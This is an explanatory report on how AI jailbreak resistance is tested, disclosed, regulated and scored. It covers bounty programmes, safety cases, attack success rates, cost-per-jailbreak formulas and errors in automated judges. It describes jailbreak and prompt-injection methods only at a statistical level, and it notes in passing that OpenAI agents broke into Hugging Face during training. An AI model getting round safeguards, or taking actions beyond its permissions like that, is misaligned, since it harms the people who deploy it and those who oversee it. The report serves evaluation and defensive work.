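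Retesting catches misuse that a change has made possible. A developer may fine-tune a model for better coding and accidentally weaken its refusals. Connecting a model to a command line may let it carry out an intrusion that it could previously only describe. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update its reports for the EU on its most capable models. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations raise the risk. Anyone can publish a jailbreak between scheduled reviews, so a company needs to retest after such events as well as on fixed dates.

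Incident response deals with misuse that has already begun. Refusal training can't undo an answer the model has already given, but staff can block the method, ban the accounts and warn the people at risk. Under OpenAI's plan, reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Staff then judge the severity of the incident, look for its root cause and check whether the law requires the company to report it.

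### How outsiders report a jailbreak

Outsiders also find jailbreaks that a company's own testers missed, and the company can fix these only if it hears about them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete reporting route. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to be admitted to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They then grade each report against criteria that the researcher can't see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI each exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programme, if they have one. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, he received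 only an automated reply.

Some secrecy is justified, because attackers can use a jailbreak that is published before it is fixed. But Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. A researcher whose method works on two companies' models may also not be free to tell the second company. Computer security researchers have usually handled this with an embargo of a few months, after which the finder may publish. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is close to that. Anyone can report a jailbreak without a non-disclosure agreement, publish once the timing is agreed and tell other affected companies, though Anthropic pays nothing for reports.

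Google objects that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. Even if fixes do take that long, Google would benefit from knowing which attacks work in the meantime. It currently offers a "thumbs-down" button and a legal complaint form instead, and neither has a place to describe a jailbreak method.

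Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, notify every affected company and publish statistics on repair times. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but developers can still ignore the reports. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has an interest in more outside testing. Much of the argument rests on the companies' published terms, which are easy to check.

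### Safety cases

If eight of a red team's hundred attacks work, someone still has to decide whether that is few enough to release the model. A safety case is a written argument for that decision, with evidence for each step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI developers have borrowed the method from older safety-critical industries.

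The AI Security Institute recommends that developers assess their safeguards in five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Third parties should either collect some of the evidence or review it. The institute's later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, explains that developers still need a threshold for turning a measured result into a decision.

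Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that worries about novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write the requests such a person would need answered, and red teamers try to get the answers while the developer records how long they take. Real bans would interrupt the test, so the developer leaves the red teamers' accounts open and adds the delay each ban would have caused. A separate team measures that delay by trying to get round the identity checks.

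The yearly risk is then

$$R = a\,D \int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the expected number of attempts per year, $D$ is the damage from each success, $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$, and $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards lower the risk by making the same progress take longer:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

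Here $r$ is the number of requests answered, $Q$ is the number of requests a novice makes per day with an unprotected model, and $E(r)$ is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards. If 200 answers take 20 days without safeguards, and evasion adds 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 80 as he would have had on day 20 without safeguards.

Suppose 20 people try each year, and each has a 10% chance of success after getting 200 answers and none before. Getting those answers takes 20 days with the unprotected model and 80 days with the protected one. Half of the people would keep going for 20 days, but only 4% would for 80. The expected number of successes a year is therefore 1 with the unprotected model (20 × 0.5 × 0.1) and 0.08 with the protected one (20 × 0.04 × 0.1). If 0.05 would have happened without AI, the protected model adds 0.03. The developer releases it if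 0.03 multiplied by the damage from one success is below its threshold.

After release, a single jailbreak posted online can remove most of the 60 days. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing, update its models daily against new jailbreaks, and buy jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls within a novice's budget. The developer must also bring rising risk under control within a month, by restricting access if necessary. In their simulation, risk takes three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month is fast enough. They accept that a month would be too slow for harms that take only days, and leave those as an open problem.

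The method's weak point is its inputs. Several claims in the example rest on "expert assessment" alone, including that the test requests are representative and that the risk estimates are cautious. It is hard to see how anyone could measure the share of would-be attackers who give up before day 80. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that too much caution could lead to false alarms. The method is still useful because critics can argue that the 4% should be 15% and recalculate the result, which they couldn't do with a general claim that the safeguards are robust.

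### Results before and after mitigation

The calculation needs test results for both the unprotected and the protected model, and in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI asks developers to publish both. If a protected model gives no harmful answers, its results alone can't show whether its safeguards work or it doesn't know enough to help. A model that has the knowledge could release it after a jailbreak or a theft of the weights. If the model lacks the knowledge, its safeguards are untested, and the next version may depend on them.

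FAR.AI illustrated this with four models that are now old. It measured their knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough to pass the filters, then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests.

| Model | Chemistry questions correct | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

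o1 had more dangerous knowledge to release than Gemini 1.5 Pro if its safeguards failed, but the last column alone doesn't show this difference. FAR.AI used the questions as a stand-in because it had no access to the unprotected models. Switching off the filters leaves trained refusals in place, so the developer has to test a version trained to answer everything. This is one reason FAR.AI wants government institutes to have access to such versions. Disclosing full scores might also show attackers which models are worth attacking. FAR.AI's minimum request avoids most of that problem because it asks developers to disclose only whether a model exceeds a danger threshold set beforehand.

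### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the method to an earlier decision, whether to start or continue a reinforcement-learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment. They address models that misbehave during training, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. A completed case would therefore provide little evidence about whether a user can jailbreak the finished model.

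The procedure could be useful against misuse too. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team must reply. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, has a veto. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence. If a new problem undermines the case, it triggers a plan to pause the affected runs. A dissent report would suit Clymer's kind of argument especially well, because someone with no stake in the release could challenge the guesses about attackers.

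OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September. By 18 November it had introduced them, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which says a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before public release. The reviewers with vetoes are employees of OpenAI, which wants to release the model.

### What compliance mapping proves

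Vendors such as HiddenLayer also sell compliance mapping, which links each test finding to a clause in a law or standard. The usual targets are the EU AI Act, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The EU AI Act is law, while the NIST framework is voluntary American guidance that groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and outside bodies can certify a company against it.

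Suppose a provider finds that 40 of 100 adversarial prompts produce harmful answers. It can link that test to NIST's "measure" function, ISO/IEC 42001's risk assessment requirements and the EU AI Act's adversarial testing requirement. The same three links apply whether a repair reduces the number of successful prompts to 5 or fails and leaves 60. The mapping shows that somebody ran a test relevant to each clause. It saves an auditor time, and a clause with no linked test may reveal work that nobody has done. But it doesn't show that the test was good, that the model did well, or that a regulator would accept the link.

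How a company words the link between its policies and a standard or law also matters. OpenAI states that its governance framework is "designed to meet" baseline requirements under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but describes its approach as only "informed by" ISO 42001 and the NIST framework. An outsider can check a claim to meet a requirement, but almost any policy could be "informed by" a standard. Even a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can sell a model that is easy to jailbreak, because the certificate covers the company's management processes.

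### The law in December 2026

None of the main laws sets a level of jailbreak resistance that a model must reach.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the tests themselves. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself, ordering a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate, so the Commission would have to argue from the evidence that a provider had done too little.

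Illinois has the strictest rule on outside checks. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Annual independent audits begin a year later for large frontier developers, which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes as those with revenue above $500 million. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that the auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the audit covers internal controls. A developer could therefore pass by publishing its safety framework, following it and making the required reports, even if its model were easy to jailbreak.

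Outsiders will also see only part of the result. Carahsoft, a reseller to government agencies, says developers must publish a summary and a redacted report, but DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. Carahsoft lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury.

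Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test their mitigations. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't require an audit. California's AB 1405 provides for a state register of people and firms that audit AI systems. The register can help clients find an auditor or check an auditor's standing, but it doesn't set a pass mark for models.

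Developers have started to ask for common rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national requirements based on capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI also proposed that companies prove their safeguards are sufficient whenever a model is about to cross a shared capability threshold. OpenAI would base the threshold partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The threshold could help determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, but it doesn't measure how strong those safeguards are, and the proposal leaves open how the requirement would be enforced.

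### Should the firm that hardens a model also certify it?

A provider that certifies a model it has hardened has a conflict of interest, because a bad result would make its repair look poor and might lose it the next contract. Even if the provider is honest, a team that thought of thirty kinds of attack when it wrote the training data will probably think of the same thirty when it writes the final test. The model will do well on those, and the client will learn little about how it handles attacks the team didn't think of.

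There are still good arguments for using one firm. The provider already understands the system, which a new firm may need weeks to learn. Each extra firm also means more people handling working jailbreaks. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, cites an industry association's argument that the audits required in Illinois have no standard method, no credentialed auditors and no agreed rules of evidence. The association represents technology companies, but the shortage is plausible for such a new kind of work.

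Most of these arguments support letting the provider retest during repairs, when speed and familiarity help most. They are weaker for the final assessment, where a second firm can use attacks that the hardening team has never seen. A laboratory that will base a release decision on the result should pay for the second firm, though a small business with an internal chatbot might reasonably save the money.

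McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, says that an auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer beyond its audit fee, and that the fee can't depend on the result. A firm with a separate contract to harden the same model would probably fail that test. The developer still pays the auditor, which may want to be hired again the next year.

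An independent assessor also needs access and the freedom to publish. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

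## How hardening is scored and what a score supports

The client usually gets the result as a number, whoever tests the model: a percentage of successful attacks, a score out of 100, hours of expert work or dollars spent. None of these directly measures the risk that someone will misuse the model and cause harm. To estimate this risk from the score, the client has to know how the testers calculated the score and accept several assumptions.

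### One attempt or fifteen

An attack success rate can count every attempt separately, or it can count the cases in which at least one of $k$ attempts works. The second count matters more when the attacker can retry for free. If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For the injection test on Claude Opus 5, this formula gives a higher success rate than the one reported. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that test AI. From the 0.2% rate for one attempt, the formula gives 1 − 0.998<sup>15</sup>, or about 3.0%, for 15 attempts, but the system card passage that Schneier on Security quotes gives 2.0%. Rounding can't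 explain the whole difference, because even a single-attempt rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

The difference is larger for models that fail more often. The table also includes Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for that model from an earlier Gray Swan test.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success within them | Success if independent |
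|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula overestimates the success rate because some cases are much easier to break than others. Suppose a test has 3,000 cases. In 100 of them each attempt has a 6% chance of success, and in the other 2,900 no attempt ever works. One attempt at each case breaks about 6 of them, or 0.2%. Fifteen attempts at each break about 60, or 2.0%. Both rates match Opus 5's. After 100 attempts at each, almost all the weak cases are broken, but the rate is still only 3.3%, whereas the formula predicts 18%.

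Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker. Someone who reads each failure and revises the next attempt has a better chance on the fifteenth attempt than on the first. An adaptive attacker can therefore succeed more often than the formula predicts, even though the formula overestimates the results in this table.

Comparisons between models also change with the number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Opus 5 to fail within 15 attempts, but about fifteen times as likely to fail on a single attempt. A vendor can report only the more flattering ratio, so a client should ask for the attack success rate at several numbers of attempts $k$, including one close to the number a real attacker could make.

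### No successes in a thousand attempts

If testers draw 1,000 attacks at random and none works, the true success rate could still be above zero. The usual way to find an upper limit is to ask which rate would produce 1,000 failures in a row only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.003$$

The testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. A common shortcut for calculating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

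The limit covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares leading models using 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques, drawn from more than 100 million possible ones. If a model resists all 1,000, up to 0.3% of the possible combinations might still work, or 300,000 in every 100 million. The calculation doesn't cover techniques that FAR.AI left out of its collection.

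The trials also have to be independent. If the testers tried each of 50 attacks on 20 harmful requests, they made 1,000 attempts. But if each attack tends to work on all the requests or none, the result is closer to 50 trials than to 1,000, and the upper limit on the share of attacks that work rises to 5.8%.

### Safety lost under attack

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, compares a model's behaviour before and during an attack. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define the resilience gap as

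$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe rate without attack} - \text{safe rate under attack}$$

The safe rate is the share of responses that don't violate the benchmark's policy. The testers send harmful prompts as they are, then send them again with widely known jailbreaks applied. The same automated judge grades both sets of responses, so a gap between the two safe rates can't come from a switch to a stricter judge.

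The gap is useful to a developer who already has a model that refuses plain requests and wants to know how easily attackers can get past those refusals. It is a poor way to rank models, because a model with no safeguards could have a gap of zero. Suppose one model is safe on 98% of plain prompts and 88% under attack, while another falls from 60% to 55%. The second has half the gap but gives almost four times as many harmful answers under attack.

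Version 0.5 covered 39 text models, and their average safe rate fell by 19.81 percentage points, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. MLCommons claims that the attacks compromised every model, but only 35 received a lower grade. Each of the five grades covers a range of safe rates, so a model can get worse without moving down a grade. Five models that accept images as well as text lost 25.27 points on average.

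Buyers can't use these results to choose a model, because MLCommons tested only open-weight models and withheld their names. The prompts also came from the practice set that MLCommons gives to developers. A developer who trained on that set would probably get an inflated safe rate without attack. If the training helped less against the jailbreaks, the gap between the safe rates with and without attack would widen. MLCommons also notes that the test is in English, that each conversation has a single turn, and that the judge's error rates are too high for high-stakes decisions.

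MLCommons planned to fix some of this in version 1.0, with a more accurate judge, more attacks, more languages and public leaderboards. It scheduled the release for the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still listed the benchmark as a version 0.5 draft, and it appears not to have released version 1.0 since.

### CASI and other indices

Security companies often combine their results into an index. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) ranks models each month by the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), which measures resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections. Higher scores are better. A single number is convenient, but the scores of four familiar models moved in a suspicious way during 2026:

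| CASI score | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |

Changes to the test are a more likely explanation than all three developers weakening their models in June and repairing them by August. F5 Labs adds new attacks to the test, as it did in October 2025. Yet in its June commentary, F5 Labs described the lower Qwen scores as a steep decline in that family of models.

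A model's rank within one month is more informative. The Qwen model was fifth in May and June and sixth in July and August, although its score moved by 15 points. To measure the effect of a repair, a client needs the same test before and after it, rather than a simple comparison of this month's index with an old one.

F5 Labs also publishes an Agentic Resistance Score (ARS), which rates how well models that carry out multi-step tasks resist attacks. In August, Microsoft's Phi-4 ranked seventh with 86.14, although it averaged only 4.9% on ordinary performance tests. Its high ARS could partly reflect weak capability, since a model that fails at ordinary tasks may also fail at tasks an attacker gives it. F5 Labs prints the performance figure next to the ARS, so readers can spot such cases.

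Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also counts over-refusal. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. As with aiXamine's total, a model with weak resistance to jailbreaks can score well overall if it does well on the other tests.

Cisco (2026), which publishes its own leaderboard, recommends that developers report attack success separately for each family of attack whenever they release a model. Separate rates are better than a single index for deciding what to repair. If attacks that hide the request in a code succeed 40% of the time and role-play never works, the developer knows to start with the coded requests, but couldn't tell that from an average of 20%.

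### Hours of expert work

The time skilled people need to find a jailbreak reflects the difficulty an attacker faces better than a percentage does. Clymer's safety case, for instance, depends on how many would-be attackers give up before they succeed. But a total number of hours is easy to misread. Quoting the 1,736 hours of red teaming makes Anthropic's newer classifiers look stronger than quoting the 30 hours spent on the one serious jailbreak.

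A single success gives very little information about the average time between serious jailbreaks. If they occur at random at a steady rate, finding one in 1,736 hours gives a 95% confidence interval from one every 310 hours to one every 69,000 hours. If the team had found none in 1,000 hours, the shortcut from the previous calculation would put the average at at least about 333 hours per jailbreak.

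The assumption of a steady rate is doubtful because red teamers learn as they work and some are much better than others. Two hundred people working five hours each may achieve less than one expert working a thousand. Better software can also shorten the work without any change in the model. The hours measure the effort needed to find a jailbreak the first time. If the finder posts it online, the next person may need only a minute to copy it.

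### Dollars per jailbreak

FAR.AI expresses the effort of jailbreaking a model as a dollar cost. Its main figures, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are the money spent on a random search of each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons. Because an attacker needs only one, they also estimate the cost of finding the first.

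Their imaginary attacker takes candidate jailbreaks in random order. The attacker tries each on 8 harmful requests and drops it if fewer than half get a harmful answer. The survivors go through a longer test of 103 requests, which include the first 8, and the attacker stops at the first candidate that works on at least 75% of them. The number 103 is the smallest sample that reliably distinguishes a jailbreak that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time. The expected cost is

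$$\text{cost} = c \times \left[8 + s\,(103-8)\right] \times \frac{N}{W} \times D$$

Here $c$ is the average price of one attempt, $s$ is the average chance that a candidate passes the short test, $N$ is the number of candidates, $W$ is the number expected to pass both tests, and $D$ is a correction for candidates that resemble each other.

Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, 5% of 1,000 candidates survive the short test, and 10 would pass both tests. Each candidate needs 12.75 attempts on average, and the attacker tries about 100 candidates, so the first universal jailbreak costs about $25 before the correction. Skipping the short test and running all 103 requests on every candidate would raise that cost to about $206. FAR.AI's estimate for Grok 4.5 on chemical weapons is also lower with the short test, at $102 compared with $719 without it.

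The correction $D$ starts from the techniques that make up each candidate, leaving out any that all candidates share. For two candidates, the overlap $\rho$ is the number of techniques they have in common divided by the number that appear in either. If one uses techniques A, B and C and another uses B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Then

$$D=\frac{\sum_u\sum_v w_u w_v\,\rho_{uv}}{\sum_v w_v^2}$$

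where $w_v$ is candidate $v$'s chance of passing both tests. Ten equally good candidates that have nothing in common give a $D$ of 1. If every pair overlaps by 0.5, $D$ is 5.5, and if all ten are identical, it is 10. In the example above, a $D$ of 5.5 would raise the cost from about $25 to $140.

Timm and colleagues argue that ten versions of one idea are only slightly easier to find than one version, and therefore harder to find than ten different ideas. This isn't true of the attacker they describe, who picks at random from 1,000 candidates, of which 10 work. That attacker will need about 100 picks whether the 10 are alike or not. Correcting for similarity makes more sense for an attacker with a different set of candidates, which might lack the one idea that works. It is also relevant to the developer, who could perhaps stop all ten with one repair.

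When no candidate works, the formula would give an infinite cost, so FAR.AI replaces $W$ with 3, as in the calculation for a test with no successes. This gives "more than $14,200" for the strongest models. Every model with no working candidate gets this same figure, so it reflects the limit of what FAR.AI tested and isn't an estimate of the cost of jailbreaking a particular model. An attacker using another method could still find a jailbreak for less.

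The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They include the price of the queries but not the labour of collecting and programming 67 techniques, and the formula has no term for banned accounts. A novice without the tools would pay more, and Timm and colleagues say that for such people the estimate is a relative comparison, not an absolute price. The comparison is robust, because the order of the models stayed the same when they varied the size of the short test, the thresholds and the other settings.

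### When the judge is wrong

All these measures depend on judging which answers were harmful. FAR.AI uses a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to score each answer on how far it complies, whether it addresses the attacker's goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. An answer counts as a successful attack only if it meets the threshold on all three. This strict rule should produce few false alarms but miss some real successes.

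To check it, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. The judge agreed with them on 89% of the sample. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses it wrongly flagged, was 2.3%. Its false-negative rate, the share of real jailbreaks it missed, was 23.6%. If the same error rates applied to another test, the observed success rate would be

$$\text{observed} = \text{true}\times(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\text{true})\times\text{FPR}$$

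and rearranging gives

$$\text{true}=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}}$$

If the judge wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless responses and misses 23.6% of harmful ones, an observed harmful rate of 40% gives a corrected rate of (0.40 − 0.023) / (1 − 0.023 − 0.236), or about 51%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 509 would be harmful. The judge would flag 389 of those and 11 harmless ones, for a total of 400.

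A model that never gave a harmful answer would still score 2.3% on average with this judge, so correcting an observed rate of 2% for the judge's errors gives a slightly negative estimate. Testers therefore can't tell an observed 2% from zero, and they can't meaningfully compare two models at 1% and 2% unless people also check the flagged answers. In prompt injection tests, they can often avoid this problem by checking whether the agent took the forbidden action, such as sending a file.

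By the same formula, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to score it at 75%, FAR.AI's threshold for calling it universal. A jailbreak that worked on 75% of requests would score about 58%, so FAR.AI would not count it as universal. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have found more jailbreaks than they report.

These calculations are illustrations, because FAR.AI did not draw the whole sample at random. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it chose roughly equal numbers of responses that the judge had flagged and responses that it had passed. That gives enough of both to study, but the error rates in such a sample may not apply to a test in which the judge flags only 2% of responses. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, FAR.AI drew 100 random responses from each and found no real jailbreaks, so it could not measure how often the judge misses one on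 those models.

The final error rates may also be too favourable. The team rechecked, blind, the 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, which reduced the false-negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. It did not recheck the responses on which they agreed, where both could have been wrong. Adjusting the observed 40% with the original error rates gives 54%.

The judge's errors also differ by subject. It missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% in cyber security, and it had no false positives in either. If the observed success rate were 40% in both fields, the true rate would therefore be about 60% in biology and 45% in cyber security. A developer that divided its effort according to the observed rates would give biology too little.

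MLCommons made the opposite choice and tuned its judges to avoid passing harmful answers as safe, accepting more false alarms. Using the same judge before and after an attack cancels some of the resulting error. If the judge's error rates are the same in both tests, the false alarms cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, and the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − FPR − FNR). With FAR.AI's rates, a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 15. But the error rates will differ if a jailbreak makes the model answer in an unusual form that the judge misclassifies more often.

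### From a low score to a low risk

A vendor that advertises a low attack success rate wants the client to conclude that the model carries a low risk of misuse. The conclusion follows only if four premises hold:

1. The attacks in the test represent the attacks that people will really use.
2. The judge recognises harmful answers.
3. The testers attacked the same system that people can use.
4. When the system refuses, the harm doesn't happen.

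#### Do the attacks represent real ones?

A model can have a low average attack success rate and still be easy to break. Suppose a test contains 100 attacks, of which 99 never work and one works on 90% of requests. The average success rate is 0.9%, but anyone who knows the working attack will use it every time. Testers should therefore report the best attack's success rate next to the average.

Real attackers may also use methods that the test leaves out. FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the target because they cost too much to run at this scale, though it says they can work particularly well against the strongest models. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in FAR.AI's test, but that result doesn't cover adaptive attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report that researchers consistently find ways around developers' safeguards.

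Fixed tests can arguably still find the weak points with attacks that take little effort. In FAR.AI's test, a human expert combined the techniques far more effectively than random search did, but largely the same defences of Grok and Gemini proved weakest under both approaches. The two approaches' success rates across ten combinations of model and field had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. However, the expert used the same collection of techniques as the random search, and the figure covers only the two models that failed. A bad result on a fixed test is strong evidence of weak safeguards, but a good result rules out only the attacks in the test and similar ones, which is why FAR.AI calls its standard a minimum.

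#### Does the judge recognise harm?

Missed jailbreaks matter most when the score is very low, since a handful could double it. FAR.AI measured its judge's miss rate on Grok and Gemini, whose safeguards often failed, but could not measure it on the Claude and GPT models. FAR.AI's human labellers were red teamers with no specialist training in the subjects, so they could recognise a detailed recipe but not confirm that it would work.

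People can check for jailbreaks the judge missed by reading a sample of the answers it passed. In FAR.AI's audit, 200 random responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no jailbreaks, so the share of such responses with a missed jailbreak is below about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. This is reassuring but limited, because most randomly chosen attacks on these models are weak. Auditing the answers closest to the judge's threshold would find more errors for the same amount of reading. An audit should also cover the version on sale. The models FAR.AI audited were older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose clean results attracted the most attention.

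#### Is the tested system the one in use?

A model's score can depend on how people access it. Anthropic reports in the system card for Opus 5 that safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the bare programming interface, or API. A test on claude.ai would therefore overestimate the safety of a business's product that used the API without such instructions. F5 Labs couldn't tell why Grok 4.20 scored 89.61 on CASI after an earlier Grok had scored 17.94. The model might have changed, or the developer might only have rewritten a system prompt that it might change again.

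Product tests can also make a model look invulnerable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those count as 129 independent trials, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as 2.3%. The result covers Anthropic's own software, so a company that builds a different browser agent on Opus 5 can't assume it applies.

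Scores also depend on the model's settings. FAR.AI ran most of its tests with the models' reasoning set high, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak, and it gave them no tools. Its scores are fair for comparing safeguards in conversation, but they may not hold if a customer lowers the reasoning setting to save money or connects the model to a command line.

Testers can largely solve this problem with good records. Goel and colleagues list what an auditor should receive, including the versions of the benchmark and the model, the judge's settings, and a log of every prompt and response. With these, the client can check whether the tested configuration matches its own and repeat the test after a change. The records can't help if a provider changes a hosted model without notice, so the client should also rerun a small set of tests regularly.

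#### Does a refusal prevent the harm?

An attacker who gets a refusal can try another company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that overall security therefore depends on the weakest model the attacker can access. If jailbreaking three equally capable models costs $14,000, $300 and $100, the attacker pays $100. Doubling the security of the strongest model would not change that price, but withdrawing the weakest would raise it to $300.

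But models aren't equally capable, and this gives hardening much of its value. If only the strongest model can find a way into a well-defended network, an attacker gains little by switching to one that cooperates but can't do the job. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, uses this comparison in a draft system for rating cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the system gives each jailbreak from 0 to 3 points on four measures:

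- how much capability the attacker gains over what is available elsewhere
- how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

The capability gain counts most. A jailbreak that only helps someone overload a website scores 0 on capability gain, because criminals already sell that service. One that gives the attacker roughly the abilities of the model without safeguards scores 3. Anthropic had earlier published its own draft severity scale.

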